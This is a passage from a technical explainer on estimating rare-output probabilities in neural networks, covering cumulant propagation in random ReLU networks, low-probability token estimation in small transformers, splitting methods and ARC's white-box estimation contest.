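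The activation step needs an approximation, since a few cumulants don't determine the distribution of Z. The method expands the activation function f in Hermite polynomials. In the simplest case, $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c. Orthogonality then gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}[f(Z_i),f(Z_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{h_k^2}{k!}\,c^k,\qquad h_k=E[f(Y)\,He_k(Y)],$$

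where Y is standard normal. For ReLU the series begins c/4 + 0.080c². If the inputs to the activation function have third or higher cumulants, the formula gains further terms that multiply those cumulants together. The two steps then alternate until the last layer.

A few cumulants can be enough because Z is close to normal. Each entry of Z is a weighted sum of n activations, and in a random network no small group of weights dominates the sum, so the central limit theorem applies. For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error that shrinks like $n^{-K}$ as the network gets wider.

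### Why the powers need their own expansion

That result depends on handling each neuron's variance separately from the covariances between neurons. In a random network of width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 when n = 256. The second term of the ReLU series is then only 2% of the first, so one can drop it. But the same formula with c = 1 gives the variance of a single neuron's output, and there the first term alone is 0.25, 27% below the true value of 0.341. Widening the network doesn't fix this, and the error carries over into the next layer.

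The remedy is to expand the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For ReLU, the average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average of the square is exactly 1/2, which together give the correct variance. Wu and colleagues call the resulting quantities *power cumulants*. In general, these are joint cumulants of powers of different neurons, and the ordinary cumulants can be computed from them.

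Wu and colleagues also ran the method without power cumulants and without the extra summary number they track at odd orders. The error then stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

With both features included, the method estimated average outputs very well. For random ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions had about 1/1,000 of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and 1/100 to 1/10 with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, they were less accurate than sampling once the cumulants went up to order four. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like $(L/n)^K$, where L is the number of hidden layers. Comparing by operations also favors the method more than comparing by running time would, because the existing code is inefficient.

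### The tail test

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers, followed by a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, used 205 random seeds, and sorted the probabilities into seven groups by power of ten.

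The final step of this calculation is already familiar. Let μ, σ and λ3 be the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the last input, and let z = (3 − μ)/σ. For the threshold function, $h_0$ is the normal tail Q(z) and every later $h_k$ is $He_{k-1}(z)\varphi(z)$, so the general formula becomes

$$P(\text{input}>3)\approx Q(z)+\frac{\lambda_3}{6}He_2(z)\,\varphi(z).$$

This is the start of the Gram–Charlier tail formula. The summary number adds a rough fourth-order term. The two formulas also match at higher orders, where the sixth coefficient in both contains $\lambda_6+10\lambda_3^2$. So the network part of the method supplies the cumulants, and the Gram–Charlier series, which dates from the nineteenth century, converts them into a probability.

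A fair comparison gives sampling the same amount of compute as cumulant propagation. That allowed N = 5,695 draws, so sampling fails for probabilities below 1/N, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The error score is the root mean squared error in each group divided by the root mean squared probability, so always guessing zero scores 100%. At a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N, sampling would score about 1,000%, while cumulant propagation scored under 30%. Cumulant propagation remained the best method until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, and at small enough probabilities no method clearly beat guessing zero.

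For a normal variable, these probabilities correspond to 3.6, 4.6 and 5.5 standard deviations. A gamma variable with a skewness of only 0.05 exceeds 4.6 standard deviations about 2.1 times as often as a normal one, and 5.5 standard deviations about 3.5 times as often. The formula with one skewness term gives factors of 1.8 and 2.4, which are about 15% and 32% too low, and the error keeps growing at higher thresholds.

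Wu and colleagues included two other baselines. The Gaussian baseline estimates the mean and variance of the last input from samples and assumes that the input is normal. The other also estimates the third cumulant from samples, then applies the same final formula as cumulant propagation. For probabilities below 1/N, the methods ranked from best to worst were cumulant propagation, the sampled third cumulant, the Gaussian baseline, always estimating zero, and plain sampling. Replacing the sampled mean and variance in the Gaussian baseline with computed ones made little difference, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

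Computing the third cumulant helps because it avoids the sampling noise that comes from estimating it. With 5,695 draws from a nearly normal variable, the standard error of the skewness is about 0.03, which is not much smaller than the skewness in the gamma example. At 5.5 standard deviations, an error of that size changes the probability estimate by about 90% of the normal tail probability.

Relative error barely distinguishes one low estimate from another, so an estimate described as "no better than zero" may still have roughly the right order of magnitude. It may also be much too high, and the summary figures don't show which.

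### Small trained language models

Wu and Hilton instead studied three small trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. The event was that the network gave a particular *token*, a word or piece of a word, the highest score as the next token. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random English words, in which each token was independent of the others.

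The reference answers came from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs (2³²) per distribution and picking up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,536 runs (2¹⁶), too few for most of the target tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

Two of their methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers:

- *Gaussian Logit Difference* looks at the margin by which the target token's score exceeds or falls short of the highest score. It estimates the margin's mean and standard deviation and treats the margin as normal.
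- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits the vector of activations before the final scoring step into a part along one well-chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every sampled part with every sampled remainder, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

The other two methods are forms of importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely, then reweight the results. They build this distribution by multiplying each input's probability by an exponential of a score, which is exponential tilting again, applied to text. One method scores each token separately, using that token's average effect on the target's score. The other scores the whole input and explores possible inputs with a random walk.

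To compare methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q,

$$\frac pq-\log\frac pq-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Since an estimate of zero would cost an infinite amount, they first passed each method's output through a fitted curve that replaces zeros by a small positive number. The average losses were:

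| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole input | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The second row comes closest to testing low-order cumulants, and the result is poor. Even with four extra parameters fitted to the known answers, the mean and variance of the margin were hardly more informative than giving every token the same probability. The test is weaker evidence about what a third or fourth cumulant would add.

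Quadratic Logit Decomposition has a different weakness. It assumes that its two parts are independent, but its construction only guarantees that they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling. More samples would have removed the random error, so the remaining error must come from the assumption of independence.

Importance sampling performed best, but it has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the bits as random. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation methods. Training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate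 also amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and data in July 2026 with another method. It samples activations instead of text, and reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors from real inputs, and compute the target token's margin for each.
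2. Set a threshold that about 40% of them exceed. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move every vector by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold. The steps follow a distribution fitted to the real activations.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the target token wins, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

An event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages, because 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. No stage involves a rare event, so the method doesn't need a lucky sample. However, it estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the vectors it visits may not correspond to any text.

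The estimates can depend heavily on the shape of the fitted tails. Parulekar and Liu normally fit a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom to each coordinate. They also tried other distributions on 12 target tokens for the hexadecimal inputs. The share of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low was 0% with 3 degrees of freedom, 8% with 5, 50% with 10 and 92% with a normal distribution. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which did best, doesn't have a finite third cumulant. For two other kinds of input, the choice of distribution made little difference.

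The methods also err in different ways. Importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens and returns zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition usually gives estimates that are too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token. Repeated runs on the same token give similar estimates, so averaging them would not remove most of this variation.

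### When underestimates cost more

Which method is best depends on how the loss penalizes errors. Parulekar and Liu use a family of losses with an adjustable parameter α. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too high about as much as one ten times too low. At α = 2, it is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's loss, so it penalizes the low estimate nearly five times as much as the high one. A small constant keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so there is no need to fit the curve, which would require the true probabilities.

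| Method | Equal cost: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, whole input | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

The two columns use different scales, so losses are comparable only within a column. Splitting has the lowest loss in the first column, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition has the lowest in the second. Quadratic Logit Decomposition benefits from its tendency to overestimate, because the loss penalizes underestimates most and it rarely makes them. Importance sampling ranked first in the earlier study but ranks last here, mainly because the earlier study replaced its estimates of zero and this one does not.

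A few severe underestimates dominate the second column. For instance, most of the 2,017 comes from one of the eight input distributions. The reference answers are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ gives only about four hits in 4.3 billion runs. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer did best in every comparison at equal compute. Splitting is also slow, taking about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with just over one second for Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

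Both studies use settings far from the harmful behaviour that motivates the problem, because real prompts don't consist of independent random tokens and a dangerous action usually takes more than one token. Parulekar and Liu describe related work on more realistic events. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's random replies to a fixed prompt are harmful, by sampling replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting them. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to forecast the risk at deployment scale from a small test.

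### Can cumulant propagation reach trained networks?

None of the language-model methods above computes cumulants from the weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how its researchers hope to do this for trained networks, using a plan it compares to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, and the inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each one.

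The estimate would need extra information, which the Alignment Research Center calls "advice". In a random network the lowest-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order ones important. A layer of 256 neurons has far too many high-order cumulants to track, so the advice would specify which ones to keep. One proposal is to describe the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution produced by training. The earlier example gives some reason for hope, because a single well-chosen high-order cumulant was enough to reveal the rare mode.

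The broader argument for optimism is a conjecture that Wu and colleagues endorse but call bold. It holds that analytic reasoning can match any other estimation procedure if one also knows how the network came to have its weights. If it is true, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

The evidence so far comes mostly from networks where the central limit theorem applies. Training adjusts weights to reduce a loss, so a few of them may dominate a sum, and their effects may not average out. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising a cumulant-based estimate of the loss. The method worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random weights, and the weights stop being random once training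 begins.

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 essay on tail risk had already raised a more basic objection, that modelling activations one layer at a time can discard information a later layer needs. For example, suppose a layer produces 20 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first 19 are independent and the last is their product, so the number of −1s is always even. Any 19 of the 20 numbers are independent, so all cumulants up to order 19 match those of 20 independent signs. If the next layer checks whether the number of −1s is odd, the true probability is zero, but those cumulants are also consistent with a probability of one half. Advice could fix this by specifying the one joint cumulant of order 20 that matters, but this requires finding that cumulant first.

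The structured-distribution proposal also has a known gap. The Alignment Research Center notes that a network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The useful structure could then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests, calls trained networks the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard", and regards random networks as a place to develop the tools. It organises a contest on random networks with Alignment Research Center. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center promised at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates. The contest scores estimates of average outputs, not tail probabilities.

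*Everything we tried*, which 504aldo published in September 2026 while the contest was still running, presents one of the ten or so best entries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code under 504aldo's direction. The networks had width 1,024 and depth 16. Tracking only means and covariances gave a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third cumulants and an approximate fourth reduced it to 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, and after adjusting for computation the entry beat sampling by a factor of about 200. This is less surprising than the depth suggests, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that the ratio of depth to width is what matters, and 16/1,024 is the same ratio as 4/256.

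Another method required less computation: it kept only means and covariances and corrected each neuron separately with an Edgeworth or Gram–Charlier term. The error stayed at about 4 × 10⁻⁶, no better than with no correction, because correcting each neuron separately leaves out the joint third cumulants of different neurons, which carry information needed for the next layers.

The approximate fourth cumulant shows how much such an estimator can depend on the networks being random. 504aldo found that one part of it was almost a fixed multiple of the covariance, with a different multiple for each layer. Omitting that part roughly doubled the error. Using the multiple instead took almost no computation and gave an error only about 10% larger than computing the part in full. The multiples came from a fit to eight random networks, and 504aldo doesn't know why the relation holds. It may not hold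 in trained networks.
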